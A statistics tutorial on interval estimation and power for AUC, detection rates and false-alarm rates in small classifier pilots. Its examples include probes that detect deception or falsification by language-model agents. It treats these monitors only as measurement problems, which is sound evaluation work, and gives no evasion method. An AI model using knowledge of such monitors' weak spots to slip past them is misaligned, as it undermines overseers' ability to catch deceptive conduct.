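The bootstrap is most useful when items are related, because a team can then resample whole groups of items. In simulations reported in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation of the area under the ROC curve*, ordinary bootstrap intervals, which ignore these groups, contained the true AUC only 63 to 82% of the time when observations from the same subject were strongly correlated.

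### Newcombe's interval

A more direct fix is to give each limit its own standard error, as in the interval associated with Newcombe (2005), *Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann–Whitney statistic*. Its limits are the two true AUCs from which the observed AUC would be 1.96 standard errors away. In the running example, the lower limit is 0.755, where the standard error is 0.0484, and 0.755 + 1.96 × 0.0484 gives the observed AUC of 0.85. The upper limit is 0.910, where the standard error is 0.0305.

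Newcombe's version of the Hanley-McNeil standard error formula multiplies both variances by the average class size minus 1, instead of by m − 1 and n − 1. This makes no difference in a balanced pilot. In an unbalanced one, it removes the asymmetry that the exponential assumption introduces, so the interval is the same for 10 harmful and 90 harmless items as for the reverse. With 10 harmful and 90 harmless items, it runs from 0.675 to 0.935, compared with 0.630 to 0.950 for the logit interval. This narrower interval is about right if the scores are normal with equal spread in both classes, but too narrow if most of the uncertainty comes from the ten harmful items.

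The method needs only the AUC and the class sizes, so a reader can apply it to a published result. A function in R, a free statistics language, computes the confidence interval, and R Documentation's *auc.nonpara.mw {auRoc}* has examples.

Schüürhuis and colleagues combine this idea with a variance estimated from the scores. In effect, their method calculates how many independent pairs would give the same precision as the pilot, then uses that number in Wilson's interval, a standard method for proportions. In the running example, that number is 84, as calculated in the previous section. In their illustration, with 10 observations in one group and 7 in the other, the estimate is 0.80. Their interval runs from 0.53 to 0.93, while the interval corresponding to a widely used test runs from 0.55 to 1.05.

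Here are the intervals for an observed AUC of 0.85, all based on the Hanley-McNeil formula:

| Method | 50/50 | 10/90 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.773 to 0.927 | 0.697 to 1.003 |
| Logit | 0.757 to 0.912 | 0.630 to 0.950 |
| Newcombe | 0.755 to 0.910 | 0.675 to 0.935 |
| Schüürhuis and colleagues | 0.758 to 0.911 | 0.645 to 0.946 |

In the balanced pilot, the last three methods agree to within 0.003, so a team can use whichever is most convenient. The choice matters more with a 10/90 split, but even there the assumption about the score distributions affects the result just as much.

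### How often the intervals contain the true AUC

Kottas and colleagues estimated coverage by simulating studies with a true AUC of 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 and a total sample of 40, 100 or 200, split evenly between the two classes. They drew normally distributed scores with equal spread in both classes and simulated 10,000 studies for most of the methods they compared. To smooth out irregularities, they averaged the coverage at each AUC with the coverage at AUCs 0.01 higher and lower.

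The logit interval with DeLong's variance had about 95% coverage with 100 or 200 items, whatever the true AUC, and up to 96% with 40. The plain interval with the same variance reached 95% only with 200 items and an AUC of 0.7. With 40 items and an AUC of 0.9, its coverage was 89%, and an interval based on Bamber's variance estimate had 88%. An interval that assumed normal scores had only 90% coverage, even though that assumption was correct in this simulation.

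*Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) independently supports the logit interval, whose coverage was close to 95% in samples as small as 63 items in total.

Kottas and colleagues wanted something simpler, and proposed a modified Wald interval that needs only the AUC and the total number of items, N. It is a plain interval with this variance:

Variance = A(1 − A) ÷ (0.75N − 1)

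This gives 0.769 to 0.931 for the running example. A second version, for small samples, moves each limit outwards by 1 ÷ (2N). In balanced samples of 100 or more, the basic version had coverage close to that of the logit interval, although its coverage rose to 97% with 200 items and an AUC of 0.9.

This formula uses only the total number of items, so for 10 harmful and 90 harmless items it still gives 0.769 to 0.931, as if the classes were equal. When Kottas and colleagues simulated one case for every nine controls, the median coverage of the two versions fell to 76% and 78%, while that of the logit interval fell only slightly below 95%. Evaluators should therefore check the class sizes before using the modified Wald interval.

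One of their results is harder to accept. When they spread the cases' scores more widely than the controls', the coverage of the logit interval fell sharply and the intervals became narrower. With the AUC and class sizes fixed, unequal spread should increase the standard error, and DeLong's estimate of it should increase too, because the method doesn't assume equal spread. Perhaps the change in spread also moved the true AUC away from the value they were checking against, but that is only a guess. The simulation should be repeated before anyone abandons the logit interval because of this result.

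The lower limits differed little in their example with real data, a study of a blood marker for pancreatic cancer with 90 cases, 51 controls and an AUC of 0.86. The logit interval was 0.790 to 0.911, and all the other lower limits they calculated were within 0.012 of 0.790.

### Perfect separation

All of this changes when every harmful item scores above every harmless one. The observed AUC is then 1, and so is every row and column average. DeLong's method gives a standard error of zero, and the plain interval runs from 1 to 1. The bootstrap gives the same result, because any resample of perfectly separated items is also perfectly separated. The logit interval does not exist, since the log-odds of 1 is infinite. (At least one R implementation returns 1 to 1 in this case and gives no warning.)

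Bajwa and Poesio tested five activation probes for deception on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. Three of the probes had an AUC of 1.000 with a bootstrap interval of 1.00 to 1.00. The test set came from 20% of 306 facts, each in an honest and a deceptive version, so it contained about 61 facts and 122 items. Taken literally, the interval rules out a true AUC of 0.99, but 122 items are too few to rule that out. Bajwa and Poesio rightly rest their conclusions on other test sets, since the same three probes had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.71 on 742 role-playing examples.

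A perfect pilot result with 50 items per class cannot comfortably rule out a true AUC of 0.94. Suppose a classifier scores 6% of all harmful items below every harmless item and ranks everything else correctly. Its true AUC is 0.94. A sample of 50 harmful items will include none of that 6% with probability 0.94^50, or 4.5%, and the pilot will then show perfect separation.

No other arrangement of the scores could reduce the lower bound on the AUC much further. We can match each harmful item with a different harmless one to form 50 pairs that share no items. Each pair is ranked correctly with probability A, independently of the others. Perfect separation requires all 50 to be ranked correctly, so its probability is at most A^50. Setting A^50 equal to 5% gives A = 0.942, a one-sided lower bound that holds for any score distribution.

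Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues (2026), in *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, used this reasoning for a blood test that perfectly separated 28 patients with sepsis from 25 healthy people. Matching each healthy person with a different patient gave 25 pairs and a lower bound of 0.887. They explain that applying Wilson's interval to all 700 patient-control pairs, which gives 0.995 to 1.000, is invalid because those pairs come from only 53 people.

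Schüürhuis and colleagues get a similar answer by assuming the worst-case variance from the previous section. With m items in the smaller class, their lower limit is m ÷ (m + 3.84). For 50 items, this is 0.929. It is a little below 0.942 mainly because a two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end.

The available formulas give very different lower limits for a perfect result on 100 items:

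| Method | 50/50 | 10/90 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain or bootstrap | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Logit | none | none |
| Wilson, counting every pair | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Modified Wald, small-sample version | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Wilson, counting every item | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| Newcombe | 0.960 | 0.890 |
| Pairs without shared items (one-sided) | 0.942 | 0.741 |
| Schüürhuis and colleagues | 0.929 | 0.722 |

Only the last two rows are credible without further assumptions. The small-sample version of the interval from Kottas and colleagues can be computed at an observed AUC of 1, which they count as an advantage, but its lower limit of 0.995 is no more believable than 1.000. Wilson's interval on 100 items looks more reasonable, but its limit is the same even when only ten of the items are harmful. Newcombe's limit may be adequate if the scores vary smoothly. If the classifier instead fails completely on 4% of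 harmful items, its true AUC is 0.96, but 13% of balanced pilots would still give an observed AUC of 1.

As a check, consider a nearly perfect result in which one harmful item scores below half of the harmless ones and every other harmful item scores above all of them. The AUC is 0.99, and the logit interval with DeLong's standard error runs from 0.931 to 0.999. It would be strange if moving that one item up raised the lower limit to 0.995.

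For Bajwa and Poesio's probes, the bound from pairs without shared items would be about 0.952 if all the items were independent. But the honest and deceptive versions of a fact are related, and using each fact only once leaves 30 comparisons and lowers the bound to about 0.905.

### Which interval to use

| Situation | Interval |
|---|---|
| Individual scores available, at least 20 items in each class, AUC below 1 | Logit, with DeLong's standard error |
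| Only the AUC and class sizes known, classes of similar size | Newcombe |
| Only the AUC and the total known, classes known to be about equal | Modified Wald |
| Several items from the same source | Bootstrap that resamples whole sources |
| Ten or fewer items in the smaller class | Logit, with a worst-case interval beside it |
| Perfect separation | One-sided bound from the smaller class |

The smallest balanced samples that Kottas and colleagues tested had 20 items per class, so that number should not be treated as a sharp boundary. None of these intervals is suitable for comparing two classifiers on the same items, because that comparison needs the standard error of the difference between their AUCs.

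When the AUC is 1.00, Kolev and colleagues recommend stating why no ordinary interval exists, giving the one-sided lower bound, and reporting the gap between the two classes' scores. In their data, the highest healthy score was 0.142 and the lowest sepsis score was 0.419, so the separation did not depend on rounding. A team with a balanced pilot of 100 items could report "AUC 1.00, one-sided 95% lower bound 0.94".

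The worst-case interval for a small class applies Wilson's method as if the number of independent pairs were the number of items in that class. For an AUC of 0.85 with 10 harmful and 90 harmless items, this interval is 0.54 to 0.96, compared with 0.63 to 0.95 for the logit interval. With 5 harmful and 95 harmless items, it is 0.42 to 0.98, which includes 0.5, the AUC of a classifier that does no better than chance. A team in that position needs more harmful items, because a different interval method can't make up for the shortage.

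## Detection and false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold

The AUC averages over every possible threshold, but a classifier in use has only one. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate describe its performance at that threshold. In a pilot of 100 items, the detection rate depends only on the 50 harmful items and the false-alarm rate only on the 50 harmless ones, so each rate has a sample size of 50.

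If the scores in the running example are normal with equal spread in both classes, an AUC of 0.85 gives the team choices like these:

| Threshold | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| High | 14 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

No threshold could catch 45 harmful items without any false alarms, because that alone would put the AUC at 0.90 or above.

In a test set of a given size, replacing harmful items with harmless ones makes the estimate of the false-alarm rate more precise and the estimate of the detection rate less precise. With 10 harmful and 90 harmless items, if the classifier catches 9 of the 10 harmful items, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. These calculations assume that the team fixed the threshold before it saw the test items.

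### Two intervals for a rate

For 45 detections out of 50, the textbook 95% interval for the detection rate is 82% to 98%. Like the plain interval for the AUC, it wrongly uses the same standard error for both ends.

Wilson's interval corrects this as Newcombe's does for the AUC, by giving each limit its own standard error. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of items and z = 1.96, the limits are:

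Limits = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.90 and n = 50:

1. z²/(2n) is 0.0384, so the first two terms add up to 0.9384.
2. The square root is √(0.0018 + 0.000384) = 0.0467, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.0916.
3. The divisor is 1.0768.
4. The limits are 0.8468 ÷ 1.0768 = 0.786 and 1.0300 ÷ 1.0768 = 0.957.

The interval is therefore about 79% to 96%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and runs from 78.2% to 96.7%. If the true detection rate were 78.2%, the classifier would catch 45 or more items in only 2.5% of samples, and if it were 96.7%, the classifier would catch 45 or fewer in only 2.5%. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate. Because the count must be a whole number, coverage is usually above 95% and the interval is somewhat wider than necessary.

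| Items flagged out of 50 | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 7.1% | 0 to 7.1% |
| 1 | 0.4 to 10.5% | 0.1 to 10.6% |
| 14 | 17 to 42% | 16 to 42% |
| 25 | 37 to 63% | 36 to 64% |
| 45 | 79 to 96% | 78 to 97% |
| 50 | 93 to 100% | 93 to 100% |

The two methods rarely differ enough to change a decision, and both give wide intervals. At the high threshold, the team's classifier might catch as few as one in six harmful items or as many as two in five.

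### When the pilot has no false alarms

A team that raises its threshold far enough will see no false alarms at all. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance that 50 independent harmless items all pass is (1 − f)^50. For f = 2% that chance is 36%, so a clean result is no surprise. It falls to 5% when:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

Zero false alarms in 50 therefore gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 5.8%. The 7.1% in the table is the two-sided limit. The same calculation gave the lower bound of 0.942 for an observed AUC of 1.

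For n clean items the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), on certifying the risk of AI agents, credits bounds of this kind to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Turning the formula round gives the number of clean items a team needs to bring the bound down to f:

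n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f)

For f = 1%, the team needs 299 harmless items without a false alarm. For f = 0.1%, it needs 2,995. A pilot with 50 harmless items is far too small for either. Its observed false-alarm rate cannot equal 1%, because it moves in steps of 2 percentage points. A team with fewer than 100 harmless items should not report a result for the 1% operating point.

These counts are the minimum. If one false alarm occurs, the team needs 473 items to keep the upper bound on the false-alarm rate below 1%. A good classifier can also fail the test by chance. With a true false-alarm rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 299 items, and even at 0.1% the chance is 74%.

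Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the zero-count bound to tests that try to provoke harmful outputs from a model, and asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two possible rates. A run of 520 prompts with no harmful outputs is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. But the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which is very weak evidence. The same calculation applies to false alarms. A pilot with no false alarms on 50 harmless items is also about 1.3 times as likely at 0.5% as at 1%, so it barely helps the team distinguish between those two rates.

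Some evaluations already report an upper limit alongside a zero count. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a procedure for finding faults in AI systems, reports no false detections among 20 components, with an upper limit of 13.9% against a preset tolerance of 20%. It explicitly states that it does not claim the procedure has no false positives. A finer breakdown of the same data gives 0 out of 54 and a limit of 5.4%, which the paper treats as descriptive. That seems right, since splitting the results for 20 components into more rows adds no independent components.

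### The dispute over normal-theory error bars

The textbook interval is still common in language model evaluation. It is based on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should not rely on the interval with fewer than a few hundred items. They list Miller's 2024 guide to adding error bars to evaluations among the works that recommend or use the interval.

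To test the formula, they drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 in all. They computed intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. In small samples, the textbook and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated levels. Wilson's interval stayed close to its stated levels, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. They found Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide. For 45 detections out of 50, their Bayesian interval is 78.6% to 95.6%, almost the same as Wilson's.

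A second set of simulations comes from Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which introduces a software package called evalstats. Arawjo used twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98% and simulated 2,000 datasets for each combination of pass rate and sample size. These are the coverage figures for nominal 95% intervals:

| Method | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
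| Textbook | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% |

With 50 items, the bootstrap interval covered the true rate 87.8% of the time and Wilson's interval 95.2%. With 100 items, the bootstrap's coverage rose to only 91.4%. Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval for pass/fail data and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The two papers differ slightly on Bayesian intervals, because the one Arawjo tested had good average coverage but fell to 81% in its worst case.

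The bootstrap did much better when Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results and took the full benchmark's average as the truth. Coverage was 93.6% with 50 items and 95.3% with 100. The simulations probably gave worse coverage because a third of their pass rates were at most 5% or at least 95%, where the interval often has zero width. The real-data results may be reassuring for a team measuring ordinary accuracy, but not for one measuring false alarms, because it wants a rate close to zero, where the textbook and bootstrap intervals fail.

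Exact binomial calculations for 50 items show how much depends on the true rate:

| True rate | Textbook coverage | Wilson coverage | Clopper-Pearson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| 90% | 88% | 97% | 97% |
| 98% | 64% | 92% | 98% |

The figures for a true rate of 98% also apply to a false-alarm rate of 2%. The Wilson interval's coverage is slightly below its stated level at these rates, so a team that needs a guarantee about false alarms should use Clopper-Pearson or the one-sided bound.

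There is no practical reason to prefer the textbook formula to Wilson's interval. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula usually works when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse in large samples.

Neither paper tested intervals for the AUC. Bowyer and colleagues studied proportions, differences and odds ratios between proportions, and the F1 score. Arawjo studied averages (including proportions) and differences between averages. The warning against the bootstrap therefore applies directly to detection and false-alarm rates, but only tentatively to the AUC. The coverage simulations by Kottas and colleagues are a better guide for the AUC.

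### A high AUC with a weak operating point

False-alarm rates below 2% take up only a fiftieth of the width of a ROC curve. A classifier that caught nothing until its false-alarm rate reached 2%, and everything from there on, would have an AUC of 0.98. It would be useless to a team that cannot tolerate more than 1% false alarms.

The probes in *AgentDecept* come fairly close to this. The experimenters took recorded runs of AI agents on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, and replayed them through an open-weight language model. A probe scored each token of the agent's text, and the highest score became the score for the run. One probe looked for falsification, meaning a false claim that the record of the run contradicts. A combined detector fired if any of three probes, for falsification, concealment or evasive wording, crossed its threshold. The detection counts below follow from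 the published percentages:

| Detector | Deceptive / other runs | AUC | Caught at 1% false alarms | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 7 (18.9%) | 21 (56.8%) | 37 (100%) |
| Combined | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 7 (17.9%) | 14 (35.9%) | 29 (74.4%) |

The falsification probe's detection rates come from only 37 runs, so reporting them to three digits greatly overstates their precision. Wilson's interval is 41% to 71% for 21 out of 37, and 9% to 34% for 7 out of 37. The perfect result at 5% is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 91%.

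*AgentDecept* counts detections per run but sets its false-alarm targets per neutral turn, and a run averages about 16 turns across the models tested. If false alarms occurred independently on each turn, a 2% rate per turn would result in at least one false alarm in 28% of harmless 16-turn runs.

Judging by the AUC, the true figure is probably lower. At the 2% setting, 43.2% of the deceptive runs score below the threshold, so each of them ranks below every harmless run that scores above it. An AUC of 0.979 means that at most 2.1% of pairs are in the wrong order. If that AUC compares whole runs, the share of harmless runs above the threshold can be at most 0.021 ÷ 0.432, or about 5%, and the false alarms would have to be heavily concentrated in a few runs. A team planning its reviewers' workload would want to measure this rate directly.

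The running example has a much lower AUC, so its detection rates at low false-alarm rates are also lower. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, an AUC of 0.85 corresponds to a detection rate of 28% at a 2% false-alarm rate and 19% at 1%.

### Precision when harm is rare

A reviewer who opens a flagged item wants to know the classifier's precision, which is the share of flagged items that are harmful. In the pilot at the high threshold, the classifier flags 14 harmful items and 1 harmless one, so its precision is 14/15, or 93%.

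That figure depends on the team's decision to test equal numbers of each class. In use, with b for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

Precision = b × D ÷ [b × D + (1 − b) × F]

Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 items, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 28 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless items, which is 1,998. Precision is 28 ÷ 2,026, or 1.4%, so the reviewer must read about 72 flagged items to find a harmful one.

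But the 2% comes from a single false alarm in 50 items, and Wilson's interval for it runs from 0.35% to 10.5%. Here is what that uncertainty does to precision at different base rates, with the detection rate held at 28%:

| Base rate | Precision if F = 2% | If F = 10.5% | If F = 0.35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 73% | 99% |
| 10% | 61% | 23% | 90% |
| 1% | 12% | 2.6% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.3% | 7.3% |

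At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the reviewer might read 14 flagged items for each harmful one, or might read 375. A team could easily staff for 14 but might abandon the classifier at 375, and it cannot determine from the pilot which workload to expect.

Uncertainty about the detection rate matters less. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 2%, moving the detection rate across its interval, from 17% to 42%, raises precision only from 0.9% to 2.0%. To account for both uncertainties, the team can apply to each rate the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single rate. The team draws a detection rate and a false-alarm rate at random, each from a distribution based on that rate's 50 test items, computes the precision, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the computed precisions runs from about 0.25% to 6%.

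Even if a pilot produces no false alarms, the classifier's precision can be very low when harmful items are rare. Suppose the team raises the threshold until the classifier flags 10 harmful items and no harmless ones, giving a precision of 100% in the pilot. If the true false-alarm rate were at the upper bound of 5.8%, precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would be about 0.3%.

At 28% detection and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.028% for at least half of all flags to be correct. Showing that it is that low takes about 10,700 harmless items with no false alarms. Harmless items are usually easy to obtain, so a test of this size may be feasible, but it would be too large to count as a pilot.

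### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, also called recall, as the threshold falls. Detection and false-alarm rates are each calculated within one class, so adding items of the other class does not change them on average. Precision is calculated from flagged items of both classes, so the curve shifts when the class proportions change.

The six-item example from the first section shows the effect. From highest score to lowest, the items are A, B, x, C, y and z, with capitals for the harmful ones. Precision is 1 when the threshold reaches A, 1 at B and 3/4 at C. The average of these three values, a common measure of the area under the precision-recall curve, is 0.92. If the test set instead contains ten copies of each harmless item, the AUC is still 8/9, because the fraction of pairs in the correct order is unchanged. But when the threshold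 reaches C, the classifier has also flagged ten copies of x, so precision there is 3/13 and the average drops to 0.74.

A classifier that guesses at random also scores differently on the two test sets, because its precision equals the share of harmful items, which is 50% in the first and 9% in the second. An area of 0.74 under the precision-recall curve could therefore be poor on one test set and good on another, so readers need to know the class balance to compare areas between papers. They also need it to compare F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. At the high threshold, the running example has an F1 of 0.43 in the balanced pilot and about 0.03 at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

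Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow in small samples, using simulated test sets in which each item fell at random into one of four groups (harmful or harmless, flagged or not). Their Bayesian intervals contained the true F1 about as often as stated. However, these intervals apply to the mix of classes in the test set, so a team that chose a 50/50 split can't use them to estimate F1 at the base rate in deployment.

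A team can redraw the precision-recall curve for its own base rate by putting each threshold's detection and false-alarm rates into the precision formula. The new curve is correct if those rates are accurate, but with 50 harmless items, its left-hand end depends on the scores of one or two of those items. At the high threshold and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the redrawn precision is 1.4% with one false alarm and 0.7% with two. If the one harmless item that caused a false alarm had scored just below the threshold, precision would have been 100%.

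## What differences a pilot can detect

An AUC of 0.85 on 50 harmful and 50 harmless items is strong evidence that a classifier does better than chance, but weak evidence that it beats another classifier with an AUC of 0.80. Showing that two classifiers are equally good takes even more data.

A significance test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as far from "no difference" as the observed one if there were truly no difference. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. The tests below check for differences in either direction unless labeled one-sided.

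### Better than chance

If a classifier's scores have the same distribution for harmful and harmless items, its true AUC is 0.5 and every ordering of the items is equally likely. With m harmful and n harmless items, the standard error of the observed AUC is √[(m + n + 1) ÷ (12 × m × n)], whatever that distribution is. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives the same value at an AUC of 0.5. With 50 items in each class, the standard error is 0.058, so an observed AUC must exceed 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.058, or about 0.61, to be significantly better than chance. The running example's AUC of 0.85 is six standard errors above 0.5.

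Weaker classifiers often fail this test. The table shows how often a classifier with a given true AUC would pass it:

| True AUC | Power at 50/50 | Power at 10/90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 13% | 8% |
| 0.60 | 40% | 18% |
| 0.65 | 75% | 34% |
| 0.70 | 95% | 54% |
| 0.80 | over 99% | 90% |

With 10 harmful and 90 harmless items, the observed AUC has to exceed 0.69 to be statistically distinguishable from chance (0.5). With 5 harmful and 95 harmless items, it has to exceed 0.76, and even a classifier with a true AUC of 0.85 would score below that threshold in roughly one pilot in five.

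A pilot that fails the significance test does not show that the classifier is useless. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which studies what language models can report about their own computation, had the opposite problem, because with more than 11,000 paired trials an effect far too small to matter would still be significant. It therefore reports an upper limit on how far the true AUC could plausibly exceed chance, calculated as the observed excess over 0.5 plus 1.645 standard errors. This limit is just as useful in a small pilot. For a balanced pilot with an observed AUC of 0.55 and a standard error of 0.058, the limit is 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.058, or about 0.145 above chance, so the team can rule out an AUC above 0.65 but not one of 0.63.

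### Better than another classifier

Suppose the team runs a second classifier on the same 100 items and gets an AUC of 0.90. The logit intervals are 0.76 to 0.91 for the first classifier and 0.82 to 0.95 for the second. The overlap doesn't settle the comparison, because both classifiers scored the same items. If the sample contains unusually hard items, both AUCs will probably be too low, and much of that error cancels when the team subtracts one from the other.

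Separate intervals for two classifiers don't show how much of their sampling error cancels in the difference between them. Bajwa and Poesio give an interval for each of their five probes. For one behaviour, two of the probes have AUCs of 0.962 (0.95 to 0.97) and 0.968 (0.96 to 0.98). The gap of 0.006 would be less than one standard error if the two estimates were independent, but about two and a half standard errors if their correlation were 0.9, though the second figure is rough because the interval limits are rounded.

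The paired version of DeLong's method measures the cancellation directly:

1. For each harmful item, subtract its row average (the share of harmless items it outscores) under one classifier from its row average under the other.
2. Do the same with the harmless items' column averages.
3. Divide the variance of each set of differences by the number of items in that class and add the two results, as for a single AUC.
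4. Take the square root, which is the standard error of the difference between the AUCs.
5. Divide the difference between the AUCs by this standard error. A result beyond ±1.96 is significant.

For example, a vaguely worded harmful request might outscore 30% of the harmless items under one classifier and 35% under the other. It lowers both AUCs, but it contributes a difference of only 5 percentage points to the comparison.

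*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* describes the same test using a two-by-two matrix that contains the variance of each AUC and the covariance between them. With r for the correlation between the two AUC estimates:

Standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

In the example, the two standard errors are 0.039 and 0.032. If r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.036. The gap of 0.05 is then 1.4 standard errors, the p-value is 0.17, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.02 to 0.12.

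This would be a typical result even if the second classifier were truly better. Suppose the true AUCs are 0.85 and 0.90. The table shows how a balanced pilot of 100 items would perform:

| Correlation between the AUC estimates | Smallest significant gap | Power | Items per class for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 | 17% | 397 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 28% | 203 |
| 0.8 | 0.046 | 57% | 86 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the pilot has a 28% chance of detecting the improvement, and the team would need a little over 200 items per class to raise that to 80%. For the original pilot to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, the second classifier would need a true AUC of about 0.945, which means making nearly two-thirds fewer ranking errors than the first.

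The plan therefore depends heavily on the correlation between the two AUCs, which the team may not know in advance. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), provides a table for finding it from the correlation between the classifiers' scores, assuming the scores are normally distributed. Some calculators do this conversion automatically. The example on MedCalc's *Sample size* page uses AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90, a rank correlation of 0.4 between the scores within each class, and twice as many negative as positive cases. The required sample is 133 positives and 266 negatives. A team that has already run both classifiers on its pilot can estimate the correlation from its own scores, although the estimate will be imprecise.

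Pairing is impossible when the other AUC comes from a paper that used different items. Hanley and McNeil calculated sample sizes for this case. To detect a difference between 0.85 and 0.90 with 80% power in a one-sided test, each classifier needs its own 350 positive and 350 negative cases, or 1,400 cases altogether. They also found that the same difference takes fewer cases to detect at higher AUCs. Detecting a difference between 0.80 and 0.90 takes 110 cases per class for each classifier, while detecting one between 0.70 and 0.80 takes 158. Even with enough cases, the items used for the other AUC might have been easier, and no significance test corrects for that.

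Besides the running example's assumptions of independent sampling and separate training data, the paired DeLong test requires both classifiers to be fixed before the test, as *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* explains. A bootstrap can replace the DeLong formula. *pROC*, which presents a package for the statistics language R, describes a bootstrap that resamples the items 2,000 times by default, computes both AUCs on each resample, and uses the standard deviation of their differences as the standard error. Each resample contains the same items for both classifiers, so the standard error accounts for the correlation between their AUCs.

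### Comparing detection rates

The team may care more about one threshold than about the whole curve. Suppose the new classifier catches 45 of the 50 harmful items and the old one catches 40. The outcomes for individual items are:

| | Old classifier catches it | Old classifier misses it |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier catches it | 39 | 6 |
| New classifier misses it | 1 | 4 |

The two classifiers agree on 43 items, and these provide no evidence about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the seven disagreements, called discordant items. If the classifiers were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1, in either direction, would then be 2 × (7 + 1) ÷ 2⁷ = 0.125.

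The same totals could have come from other splits. If the new classifier had caught everything the old one caught and five more, the split would be 5 to 0 and the p-value would be 0.0625. If the two classifiers had missed entirely different items, the split would be 10 to 5 and the p-value would be 0.30. Under this exact version of the test, 45 out of 50 can therefore never be significantly better than 40 out of 50.

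The exact test is stricter than it needs to be, because the number of disagreements is a small whole number and the p-value moves in large steps. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives a p-value of 0.07 for the 6-to-1 split and 0.03 for the 5-to-0 split. If the true detection rates are 90% and 80% and the classifiers disagree on 14% of harmful items, the exact test has 32% power with 50 harmful items and the mid-p test has 44%. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 100 to 110 harmful items.

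For a given gap, the power depends heavily on how often the classifiers disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which examines systems that answer questions about long videos, uses this approximation for the gap that a test detects 80% of the time:

Detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(share of discordant items ÷ number of items)

With 50 harmful items, the smallest gap a pilot can detect is about 15 percentage points if the classifiers disagree on 14% of items and 22 points if they disagree on 30%. In the video study, two techniques produced gains of 3.0 and 3.5 points on the same number of questions. The 3.0-point gain was the stronger evidence because the systems in that comparison disagreed on far fewer questions.

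Pairing also greatly reduces the number of items needed in practice. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as McNemar's test. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few items to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power.

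A higher detection rate doesn't show that a classifier is better if its threshold is more lenient. The new classifier might have caught five more harmful items because it flags more items of both kinds, harmful and harmless. The team should run the same test on the 50 harmless items, but a non-significant result there would not show that the false-alarm rates are equal.

### Why significant gaps tend to be too large

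Low power also tends to inflate the differences that reach significance. In the example with true AUCs of 0.85 and 0.90 and a correlation of 0.5, the true gap is 0.05, but only observed gaps above about 0.07 are significant. Every significant result in the right direction therefore overstates the improvement by at least 40%. On average, the significant gaps would be about 0.093, nearly twice the true value.

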